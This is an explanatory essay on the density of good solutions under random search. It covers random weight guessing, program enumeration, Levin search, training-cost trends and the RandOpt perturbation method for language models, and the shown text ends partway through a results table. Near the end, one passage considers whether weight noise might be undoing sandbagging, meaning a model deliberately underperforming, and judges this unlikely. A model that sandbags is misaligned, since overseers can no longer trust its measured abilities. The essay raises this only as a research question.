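In the 1990s, researchers solved several published benchmark tasks by drawing all of a network's weights at random, without a mask, prompt or trained layer. They took this mainly as evidence that the tasks were too easy.

### Sequence tasks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds its activity back in at the next step, so it can carry information forward. Gradient descent works poorly when the important element comes hundreds of steps before the answer, because the error signal tends to shrink exponentially on its way back. Researchers had proposed remedies and tasks to test them on. *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms* (Schmidhuber and Hochreiter, 1996) showed that guessing weights at random solved many of these tasks faster than the remedies did.

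Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, later counted how many guesses were needed. They drew each weight uniformly between −100 and 100 and checked each network on 100 training sequences, most of them 500 to 600 elements long. The successful networks also classified at least 99% of new sequences correctly.

| Task | Average guesses | Bits of selection |
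|---|---|---|
| Remember the sign of the first input, three free parameters | 6 | 2.6 |
| Remember the first input, ten hidden units | 718 | 9.5 |
| Recognize and remember a pattern of three real numbers | 68,000 | 16.1 |
| Odd or even number of 1s, best wiring | 250 | 8.0 |
| Odd or even number of 1s, standard wiring | 2,906 | 11.5 |
| The same with noisy inputs | 41,400 | 15.3 |
| Check a simple grammar (Tomita 1) | 182 | 7.5 |
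| Check a harder grammar (Tomita 4) | 13,833 | 13.8 |

The number of guesses varies so much from run to run that an average over ten runs, the fewest used here, is uncertain by about a third.

The first task is easy because a single unit with a large positive weight on its own feedback keeps whatever sign it starts with. The other two parameters are the starting inputs for the two classes. Getting the signs of the three parameters right is almost enough to solve the task, and there are only eight combinations of signs. Earlier methods needed about 1,600 trials.

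The comparisons with earlier methods on the grammars are less clear, because the published figures count single sequences and checking one guess can take up to 100. On the first grammar, 182 guesses use at most 18,200 sequences, still fewer than the 23,000 to 46,000 an earlier method used. On the harder grammar, guessing could use up to 1.4 million sequences, compared with 46,000 to 210,000.

Guessing took much longer when the task needed precise weights, as with the three-number pattern and the noisy inputs. Schmidhuber and colleagues explained that successful guesses usually land in regions where exact weight values hardly matter. They expected guessing to fail completely on realistic tasks, which need either many weights or precise ones. They recommended guessing as a first check on any new benchmark. In *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (1996), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore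 tested their new LSTM network on a task that guessing could not solve quickly.

### Control tasks and Atari games

Two decades later, *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) used guessing to measure the difficulty of five simulated control tasks. For each of several small architectures, the researchers drew 10,000 networks with Gaussian weights and ran each one for 20 episodes. In CartPole, which they called trivial, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Over 3% of networks with no hidden layer solved it, so guess and check needs at most about 33 draws on average, or five bits.

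The other four tasks were harder. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it can climb a hill. In the version with continuous controls, at least one and at most about ten of 10,000 networks with two hidden layers reached the score that counts as solving the task. None of the sampled networks solved the version with discrete controls, Pendulum or Acrobot. For each architecture, this rules out a density of solutions above about 0.03%. The best Acrobot network came close, scoring −73 against a required −60, but the best Pendulum network scored −635 against a required −140.

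Networks without bias terms usually did better. With bias terms, at least 99.9% of networks got the lowest possible score on discrete MountainCar. This may be because biases make constant outputs more likely, as in the Boolean experiments, and always pushing in one direction doesn't get the car up the hill.

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested random search on networks with over four million parameters that play Atari video games from the screen image. For each of 13 games, the search ran random networks for about a billion frames in total and kept the best one. Random search scored higher than DQN on three games and higher than A3C on six. Both algorithms were widely used, and DQN had made these games a standard test.

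In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving blocks of ice to build an igloo and then enters it. One random network did this, repeated it on a harder level, and scored 3,620. Finding that network took less than an hour, whereas DQN averaged 797 after 7 to 10 days of training. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 test games with varied starts, so it had not just found a lucky sequence of moves for one particular start.

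Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of the density. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks of each generation and makes new ones by adding small random changes to them. The first generation was 1,000 random networks. In Skiing and Venture, the median run beat DQN's final score in that generation, which suggests a density of around one in 1,000 or higher. Ten bits of selection were enough to find such a network, even though each network had four million parameters. Having many parameters doesn't make a behavior rare if the task leaves most of them free.

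Beating DQN is a low standard on games that DQN plays badly. On games it plays well, random search scored far lower, with 503 against 5,861 on Seaquest and 649 against 4,280 on Assault. DQN also trained on only a fifth as many frames. Such and colleagues concluded that many Atari games may be easier than they look, and that the leading algorithms perform poorly on some easy tasks. The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, so selection over generations did improve the scores.

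### Running every small program

Researchers can sometimes measure density in a space of programs by running every program in it. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that follows a table of rules to move along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. With n states and two symbols, the table has 2n entries. Each entry can tell the machine either to write 0 or 1, move left or right, and switch to one of the n states (4n options), or to write 0 or 1 and halt (2 options). This gives (4n + 2)^(2n) possible machines, or about 27 trillion for n = 5.

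In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) covered all the five-state Turing machines, using symmetries to avoid running most of them. Each machine started on a blank tape and had 500 steps to halt. The machines that halted produced only 99,608 different strings. The most common were 1 and 0, followed by the four strings of length two. Among strings of length seven, the most common were 1111111 and 0000000, and the least common included 1110100. The string 1011 made up 0.33% of all outputs, about 7,000 times the share of 10111011.

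The outputs fit the coding theorem's link between simplicity and probability. Four-state machines gave a similar ranking of the strings, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The 500-step limit matters little for common strings, because only 50 machines in a sample of 12.3 billion halted between step 500 and step 5,000.

### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin turned the preference for short programs into a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. In phase i, the method runs every program that is l bits long for 2^(i−l) steps. Short programs therefore get the most time, and every program gets more time with each phase.

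Suppose a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps. It finishes in the first phase i where 2^(i−l) is at least t. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−l) for all programs add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. The phases through the successful one then take less than 4 · 2^l · t steps in total, not counting the time spent checking solutions.

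Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that Levin's search is slower than any other fixed algorithm by at most a constant factor. But the factor grows exponentially with the length of that algorithm's program. To match a program that runs for 1,000 steps, Levin's search needs at most about four billion steps if the program is 20 bits long, which a computer can do in seconds, and about 5 × 10^33 steps if it is 100 bits long.

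Jürgen Schmidhuber applied this search to neural networks in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997). He searched for short programs that output a network's weights, rather than guessing the weights directly. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) reproduced one of his tasks, in which a network with 100 weights has to count the 1s in a 100-bit input. The only general solution is to set every weight to 1. Gradient descent is unlikely to find it from the task's three training examples, because a weight gets no gradient unless its input is 1 in some example.

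The search tried programs of up to four numbers in a language with 13 instructions. After 74 runs it had found two programs that solved the task. Both write a 1 as the next weight and jump back to the start. If each weight were set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, the solution would have a density of 2^(−100). The same weights can thus be extremely rare under one distribution and common under another. Guessing programs only helps if a short program for the weights exists. Schmidhuber's method was also feasible only on toy problems.

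### Random learning algorithms

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how rare useful programs are when the task is to learn from data. Each program has one part that sets up the memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from the correct answers. The instructions are basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. They counted a program as acceptable if its average error was lower than that of a standard method written by hand.

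For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of eight inputs, about one random program in 10^7 was acceptable, or 23 bits. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the program's length to that of a known solution. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. One processor core would need about three years to test 10^12 programs at the researchers' top speed of 10,000 per second.

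They compared random search with an evolutionary method:

1. Remove the oldest program from a population.
2. Pick a few programs at random and copy the best of them.
3. Change the copy at random, for example by replacing one argument of an instruction, and add it to the population.
4. Repeat.

On linear regression, evolution found acceptable programs five times as often as random search, and its advantage grew as acceptable programs became rarer. On data from a small neural network, random search found nothing, while evolution discovered a two-layer network and the code to train it by gradient descent.

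Evolution is faster when a partly correct program scores better than a wrong one. Suppose a solution needs seven correct instructions, each with ten options. Guessing them all at once takes 10^7 tries on average. If every correct instruction raised the score, a search could find them one at a time in about 70 tries. The measured speedup, a factor of five, is far smaller than in this example, so in linear regression most of the steps toward a solution probably brought little or no reward.

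### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024, *Computational Life*) found that self-copying programs arose from random code without any goal or score. In one version of the experiment, they filled a "soup" with random 64-byte programs, then repeatedly picked two, joined them, ran the result and split it again. The programs could rewrite themselves and each other as they ran. Eventually a self-replicator would appear and fill the soup with copies. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs by random search.

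In a follow-up in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), whose team partly overlaps with the original one, tested whether the interactions were needed to find the first replicator. Their detector runs a program next to random partners through several generations and checks how many of its 64 bytes survive. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 do.

| How the programs arise | Programs tested per replicator | Bits of selection |
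|---|---|---|
| Every byte equally likely | 29 million | 24.8 |
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million | not a fixed distribution |
| Half of the bytes are instructions | 450,000 | 18.8 |
| The same, with the byte 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 | 16.5 |

The soup beat uniform guessing by a factor of six, but guessing with a better mix of bytes beat the soup by a factor of about 50. The byte 64 helps because it can place the program's reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart, so the copy lands in the right place. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interactions are not an especially powerful way to find replicators. But interactions let a replicator spread once it exists, so one success among millions of programs is enough to change the whole soup.

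### Sampling from a language model

Changing the mix of bytes made replicators about 300 times as common. A language model trained on code changes the distribution far more, because it has learned what code people write for which purposes. If each character of a 100-character program came at random from 95 possibilities, finding a particular program would take 657 bits of selection. Many programs can do the same job, so finding one that works would take fewer bits, but still far too many for random guessing.

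By contrast, Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems in 2021 with one sample per problem, and about 70% with 100 samples per problem. If 28.8% of samples had been correct on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. The density of correct samples must therefore have varied widely, from high on some problems to around one in 100 or lower on others.

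FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, combined this kind of sampling with evolution. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one, a separate program scores it, and good programs go back into the pool. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, in a geometry where each coordinate has only three possible values, beating the previous record of 496. It needed on the order of a million samples. According to DeepMind, its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve, which uses stronger models and edits longer programs, needs only thousands. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve system had set a record for packing circles into a square with about 150 samples.

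These numbers come from different problems, and they aren't densities. The prompts include earlier successes, so the distribution of generated programs improves during the search. Most of the selection that makes good programs common also happened before the search, when gradient descent trained the language model.

### From programs to weights

Evidence about programs may not apply to networks, because small changes tend to break programs, while a network's outputs usually change gradually with its weights. Another experiment by Knierim and colleagues can be used to estimate how fragile the replicators are. They changed each byte with probability 1/100 per round, without selection, and tested every program after each round. New replicators appeared about once per 440 million programs tested, compared with once per 29 million for fresh random programs.

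These random changes keep every byte value equally likely, so the share of replicators at any moment should still be one in 29 million. If the experiment counted each replicator only once, a replicator must have lasted about 15 rounds on average, or about ten byte changes. The other mutation rates give similar figures. Each change therefore has about a 10% chance of breaking a replicator, as if only about six of its 64 bytes mattered. Real and colleagues also found that some mutations had no effect, for example when a new instruction wrote to a memory address that the program never read. Random programs can thus tolerate many changes, but largely because much of their code does nothing.

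Networks can have a wider range of intermediate scores than programs. When Oller and colleagues ranked their random networks by average score, the scores rose smoothly on every task except the discrete MountainCar, where most networks got the minimum score. They took this as a sign that gradual learning should work in principle. A smooth ranking shows that networks with intermediate scores exist, but not that small changes to the weights lead from one to the next.

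When a model's behavior changes gradually with its weights, good weights are easier to find but no more common. The density of good linear regression programs also can't be used to estimate the density of good weights. For a linear model with eight weights, if both the correct weights and the guesses are drawn from a standard Gaussian, a guess gets all eight within 0.1 only about once in 10^10 tries. Gradient descent can typically reach that accuracy in a few dozen steps.

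## How much training capable behavior takes from scratch

Each draw in guess and check shows only whether that setting met the standard. Gradient descent also uses the slope of the loss along every parameter, so the computation it needs need not grow as 1/p.

### What a gradient adds

Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the current weights and the correct ones. The slope for each weight then equals that weight's error, so a gradient descent step of size 0.1 reduces every error by 10%. After 44 steps, all the errors are below 1% of their starting size, however many weights there are. If a random guess has a 1% chance of being that close on any one weight, each additional weight multiplies the average number of guesses needed by 100. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the slopes, finds all of them with a few times the computation needed to run the network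 once.

Real losses are more complicated than this one, and a gradient helps only if the slopes at the current setting are related to where the solution is. The slopes were all zero for the threshold unit's count of wrong answers. In sparse parity, they carry only a little information about where the solution is.

### Sparse parity

The learner sees strings of n random bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s at the same k positions is odd or even, and must find those positions. With n = 50 and k = 6, there are 15,890,700 candidate sets, or 23.9 bits of selection. Each labeled string rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 strings nearly always leave only the right one. The computation is the hard part, because a wrong set predicts the labels no better than a coin flip, even if five of its six positions are right, so testing a set doesn't show how close it is to the right one.

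Gradient descent has a related problem because it estimates each gradient by averaging over examples, which leaves some error. Different parities are uncorrelated, so any bounded quantity's squared correlations with them add up to at most 1, and at most 100 of those correlations can be above 0.1. If each average is uncertain by 0.1, measuring one average rules out at most 100 candidate sets, and ruling out all 15.9 million takes about 159,000 averages. More precise averages rule out more sets but need more examples.

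*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of k. When every label is correct, this limit doesn't apply to ordinary equation solving, which finds the positions quickly. If even a small share of the labels are wrong, researchers believe that no method can do much better than gradient descent.

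Barak and colleagues then trained 15 kinds of small network on parities with up to 30 bits and k up to 4. With a suitable learning rate, SGD solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as the theory requires, though it grew faster on larger problems. The probability that random initial weights come close to a given sparse parity shrinks exponentially in n, so SGD is far better than guessing weights when n is large. But it has no such advantage over checking every candidate set, which also takes about n^k tries.

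### Progress before the jump

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues found several signs that training was not a blind search that eventually succeeded by chance, although the pattern resembles one. None of a million runs finished much sooner than usual, whereas a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they saw different data. Beyond a certain width, adding units stopped speeding up training, although more units should have given a random search more tries.

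The slopes favor the right positions from the start. In the simplest case, a single ReLU unit has weights that are all 1, with 51 input bits (an odd number avoids ties) and k = 6. Under a simple loss, the formulas give slopes of about 7.3 × 10^−5 for the six relevant weights and 0.8 × 10^−5 for the others. The unit can't compute the parity, but its slopes would reveal the six positions given over 100 million examples, the number needed for the difference to stand out from the sampling noise.

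Barak and colleagues worked out the full course of training for an idealized network. The input bits are divided into k equal groups, each with one relevant bit, and the network multiplies together k weighted sums, one per group. All weights start at 1. The weights on irrelevant bits stay at 1, while the weight w on each relevant bit grows at the rate w^(k−1). For k = 3 this gives w = 1/(1 − t), where t is time, scaled so that w becomes infinite at t = 1. With 100 bits per group, the error changes as follows.

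| Time t | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 0% |

The weight follows the same rule throughout training, including at t = 0.9. The error drops late because a relevant bit first has to outweigh the combined noise of 99 others. After the first 80% of the training time, the error falls from 47% to 6% in the next 15%. Barak and colleagues prove that as the group gets larger, the share of training time spent above 49% error approaches 100%.

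### Grokking and abrupt abilities

Grokking is a delayed jump of this kind in accuracy on new data. The network first fits its training examples while doing badly on others, and its test accuracy rises much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022, and Barak and colleagues reproduced it by training on a small, fixed set of parity examples. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum also found hidden progress in transformers that grok arithmetic. A network that groks has trained for longer than it needed to memorize its data, so the sudden rise doesn't mean that the ability took little training.

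Abrupt abilities in language models are more disputed. In 2022 Srivastava and colleagues identified tasks that models could do only above a critical size. These jumps appear between separate models whose training compute may differ several-fold, so the ability could improve gradually between them. Scoring can also create jumps. If an answer has ten tokens and counts only when all ten are right, a model with 50% accuracy per token scores 0.1%, one with 80% scores 11%, and one with 95% scores 60%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported jumps disappear under a more gradual score.

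I doubt that scoring explains everything, since the parity networks have a one-bit answer and still show almost nothing for most of training.

 Only measurements inside the network, such as how far its weights have moved, reveal the progress there.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which has about 1.6 billion parameters, in 2019. Training took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy now runs nanochat, an open-source project in which people compete to match GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. To qualify for nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a model must beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests. In January 2026 Karpathy did this in 3.04 hours for about $73, a 600-fold reduction in cost, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). By March, a change of dataset had cut the record from 2.76 hours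 to 2.02. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at the same rental price.

Part of this saving comes from cheaper chips rather than less training. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* breaks down the cost of Karpathy's earlier $672 replication from 2024. Computation had become about ten times cheaper since 2019, and the replication used about a third as many operations, thanks to better text and fewer passes over it. More efficient use of the chips could account for the remaining factor of about two. The 2019 inputs are uncertain by up to a factor of four.

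A second contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, isolates the effect of better training methods more cleanly because the chips and data stay the same. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on web text as fast as they can. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At nanochat's rental price, the cost fell from $18 to $0.57. Most of the 31-fold gain came from fairly shallow changes, such as adopting a new software library or tuning settings. Ideas invented for the speedrun contributed a factor of 1.6.

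These figures leave out the search for the training recipe. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that worked on a version of the contest where only the optimizer and a few settings may change. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to lower the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

### How fast the required compute falls

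Algorithmic progress usually means the yearly drop in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Its newer essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts later training stages and estimates a rate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, based on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

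Rates like these may not apply to small training runs. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale. Most of the gains they could reconstruct came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. That advantage was about 8-fold for an easy target loss and 29-fold for a harder one. Their largest runs used a tiny fraction of the compute of a 2023 model, so their figures for gains at the scale of 2023 models are extrapolations. But the speedrun supports the slower rate for small models. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calculates a gain of 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, and about 2.2-fold with better data included.

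It is not settled how much of the faster rate is due to data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points to the billions that AI companies spend on data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes much of the gain since GPT-2 to using data better, for instance by not repeating the same text many times, and attributes a factor of two to four to the quality of the text itself.

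Training on text written by a stronger model saves compute for a different reason, which is that the student builds on training the teacher has already had. A better optimizer would reduce the compute needed to train the first model with an ability, but copying can only reduce it for later models. DistilBERT, an early example of copying, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, so training both models took 103% of the compute used for the teacher alone.

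Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this kind of copying reduces the training needed several-fold for a broad range of abilities and far more for narrow ones. Its main example is a set of pretrained models further trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 33.8% and R1 scored 71.5%.

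### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

On some puzzles, a network with a few million parameters can do well without learning from a stronger model. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times using the puzzle and the current answer, then updates the answer using the notes. Three cycles make a round, and TRM can take up to 16 rounds, so the same network may run up to 336 times on one puzzle.

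TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and 85% of a set of hard mazes. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids, it scored 45% and 8%, which was better than many large language models did as of October 2025. A version with twice as many layers solved only 79.5% of the Sudokus.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the answer and the notes into one state, part of which changes slowly. This raised scores by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1. They also list successors that score higher on Sudoku-Extreme, up to 99.90%.

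These models train for a long time, although papers on them often stress that they learn from only about 1,000 puzzles. Glass and colleagues made 1,000 altered copies of each Sudoku and trained for 65,104 steps with 768 puzzles at a time, which comes to 50 million presentations. Each presentation involves 21 runs of the network, seven of them with gradients. That works out to roughly 2 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, more than the fastest speedrun needs to train a small language model.

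### Compared with frontier models

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Companies no longer publish such figures for their best models, so outsiders infer them from the hardware. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* multiplies the speed of about 200,000 H100 chips by three months at 40% utilization and gets 1.3 × 10^27 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) uses the same figure for a 2026 model that is probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

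In the table, the figures for the two language-model records are upper limits, which assume that the chips ran at peak speed throughout.

| Training run | Operations | What the result can do |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun record, 1.43 minutes | at most 1.4 × 10^18 | Predict web text about as well as the smallest GPT-2 |
| Tiny recursive network | about 2 × 10^18 | Solve about nine in ten very hard Sudokus |
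| nanochat record, 1.65 hours | at most 9 × 10^19 | Match the largest GPT-2 on 22 tests |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Broad abilities of a 2025 frontier model |
| Frontier model of 2026 | about 10^27 | Broad abilities of a current frontier model |

The cheap runs have produced models that write fluent but unreliable text and models that solve puzzles with fixed rules and a single checkable answer. None of these models can write substantial software or do research. A recursive network trained on Sudoku can't process a question about anything else, and its size limits how much information it could store. Five million parameters would hold about two megabytes at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured for transformers.

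How long the broader abilities will keep requiring large amounts of compute depends heavily on the rate of progress. Reducing the requirement from 10^27 operations to 10^20, about what it takes to reach GPT-2's level now, would take seven years at tenfold a year, 23 years at twofold and 34 years at the speedrun's 1.6-fold. All three figures assume that a run of 10^20 operations can produce a model with these abilities at all. If most of the gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the slower rates are the better guide for small training runs.

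## Random changes to pretrained weights

Pretraining a frontier model takes around 10^27 operations, but adapting a pretrained model to a task can take little search. Gan and Isola found that random changes to the weights of a large pretrained model often improve it on a given task, and that choosing among a few thousand such changes can replace gradient descent in post-training. Other researchers have reproduced the gains but dispute how much the weight changes contribute to them.

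### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They added noise of σ = 0.005 to the weights of 500 copies of each model and measured the solution density δ(m), the share of copies that score at least m higher than the original model. They used m = 0, which counts every copy that scores at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the density rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

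If noise turns a few right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, roughly half the copies will score at least as well as the original, so the density would be around 50% even without any real improvement. Part of the rise in density may therefore only mean that larger models tolerate noise of this size better. The density of copies that gained at least 5% also increased with model size, which is stronger evidence of real improvement.

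To find out whether the same copies were good at everything, Gan and Isola scored 500 copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. They ranked the copies on each task and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks).

D is 0 if every task ranks the copies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size, and copies that did well on one task often did badly on others. Gan and Isola concluded that the copies are specialists rather than better all-round models. But random error in the scores also pushes D toward 1, and this effect would be stronger for large models if their copies differed less in true ability than those of small models.

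### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned these findings into a training method, RandOpt:

1. Draw N random noise vectors, usually 5,000, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Add each one to the original weights and score the resulting network on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the K networks with the highest scores, usually 50.
4. For a new question, have all K networks answer and take the most common answer.

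The method needs no gradients, and all the draws can run at the same time. On a cluster of 200 chips, a run with 2,000 draws took 3.2 minutes. With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models. The largest gain was on Countdown, where RandOpt raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6%. Accuracy was about 10% after training with PPO or GRPO.

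This comparison favors RandOpt, because RandOpt takes a vote among 50 answers to each question, while PPO and GRPO give one answer. Gan and Isola acknowledge this, and found that voting also helped the other methods. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) lists results with and without voting for 25 combinations of model and task. On average, RandOpt's best single network beat the original model by 1.6 percentage points, while the vote of 50 networks beat it by 14.4. With Llama on Countdown, the best single network scored 10.7%, no better than the original.

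Voting can turn poor networks into a good ensemble if they agree on right answers more often than on wrong ones. Suppose each of 50 networks has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and the other 80% is spread evenly over 20 wrong answers. The right answer then gets about ten votes and each wrong one about two.

Gan and Isola also trained the original model on answers from the 50 networks, so that a single model could answer without a vote. With Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, this model scored 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote and 79.8% for the original. The extra training took about 2% as much compute as the search but, unlike the search, it used gradient descent.

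### Why pretraining matters

RandOpt fails without pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied it to untrained networks, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every size. Among pretrained models, it did not improve the smallest GPT-2 and helped Qwen2.5 0.5B only a little. Gains grew quickly with model size from about 1.5 billion parameters.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal from the values before it. They drew 1,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.002 and tested how well each continued a straight line. The result depended on the pretraining:

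- **None:** The noise hardly changed the predictions. Stronger noise changed them but still produced no good continuations. This is the needle-in-a-haystack regime.
- **Many kinds of signal, including sine waves, lines and square waves:** The copies continued the signal in many different ways, and some came close to the line. This is the thicket regime.
- **Lines only:** The original network was already almost perfect, so noise had nothing to improve. Gan and Isola call this a plateau.

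In the thicket regime, the noise mostly seems to select among kinds of continuation the network has already learned. Gan and Isola suspect that varied pretraining data creates the thickets around language models too, but they leave the question open.

Varied pretraining data may not always be necessary. In *When does RandOpt work?*, Liu pretrained a similar network on sine waves alone and then adapted it to a single wave, in some cases much longer than those in the training data. At the original length, Adam's error was about 30 times smaller than RandOpt's. At five times that length, the error fell from 0.56 before adaptation to 0.08 with RandOpt and 0.23 with Adam. Liu suggests that long sequences make the loss too rugged for gradients to be useful. The results varied noticeably with the random seed, and Liu didn't tune either method systematically.

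### A budget of twelve bits

Choosing the best of 5,000 draws provides log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits of selection, and keeping the top 1% provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for each network kept. RandOpt can therefore find only behaviors that are already fairly common around the pretrained model. A behavior must have a density of about 0.06% or higher for a 95% chance of appearing in at least one of 5,000 draws, and around 1% for all 50 networks in the vote to have it.

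A secret ten-digit number, for example, takes 33 bits to specify. If the noise made the model equally likely to produce any ten-digit number, the chance that at least one of 5,000 copies would produce the secret one would be about one in two million. The vote as a whole can't hold much more information about the task, because specifying which 50 of the 5,000 draws to keep takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

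Finding slightly rarer changes takes many more draws. Reaching twenty bits would take about a million draws, or 200 million answers if each draw is tested on 200 questions. Gan and Isola found that the gains leveled off as N grew, and they suggest that going much further may require leaving the thicket and using a more structured search.

A change in how the model writes its answers may lie within this range. Gan and Isola broke down the results for Qwen2.5 3B on 1,319 GSM8K problems, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but whose answers the checker had rejected because of their format. Another 12.3 points came from problems the original had got wrong. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on problems the original had answered correctly.

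These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under this strict check. In the main results, the same model starts at 79.8% and gains 7.3 points. The apparent benefit of adding noise, and therefore the density of improvements, can depend heavily on how strict the checker is about format.

Gan and Isola also considered whether the noise was undoing sandbagging, performing below true ability on purpose or as a result of training. They think this is unlikely, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose public training data and methods include no deliberate sandbagging.

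### The same gains with frozen weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran Gan and Isola's code and got similar gains. They then tested how much of the model they had to change. With OLMo 3 7B Instruct on Countdown, adding noise to all the weights raised accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single component of the model's first block, such as one attention matrix, gave at least 85% of this gain.

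Next, Dufour and colleagues left all the weights unchanged and altered the scores that a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before picking one. They drew a random number for each token and added it to that token's score, using the same numbers for every question and every step of an answer. One set of numbers might make the model slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "therefore". They drew 1,000 such sets, kept the best 50 and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

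On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise with the same number of draws reached 74.7%. The table compares the methods on all seven tasks, in percent, using 5,000 draws for weight noise but only 1,000 for the output bias. The last column shows the result of a vote over 50 random samples from the original model, with no noise or selection.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output bias | Sampling |
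|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
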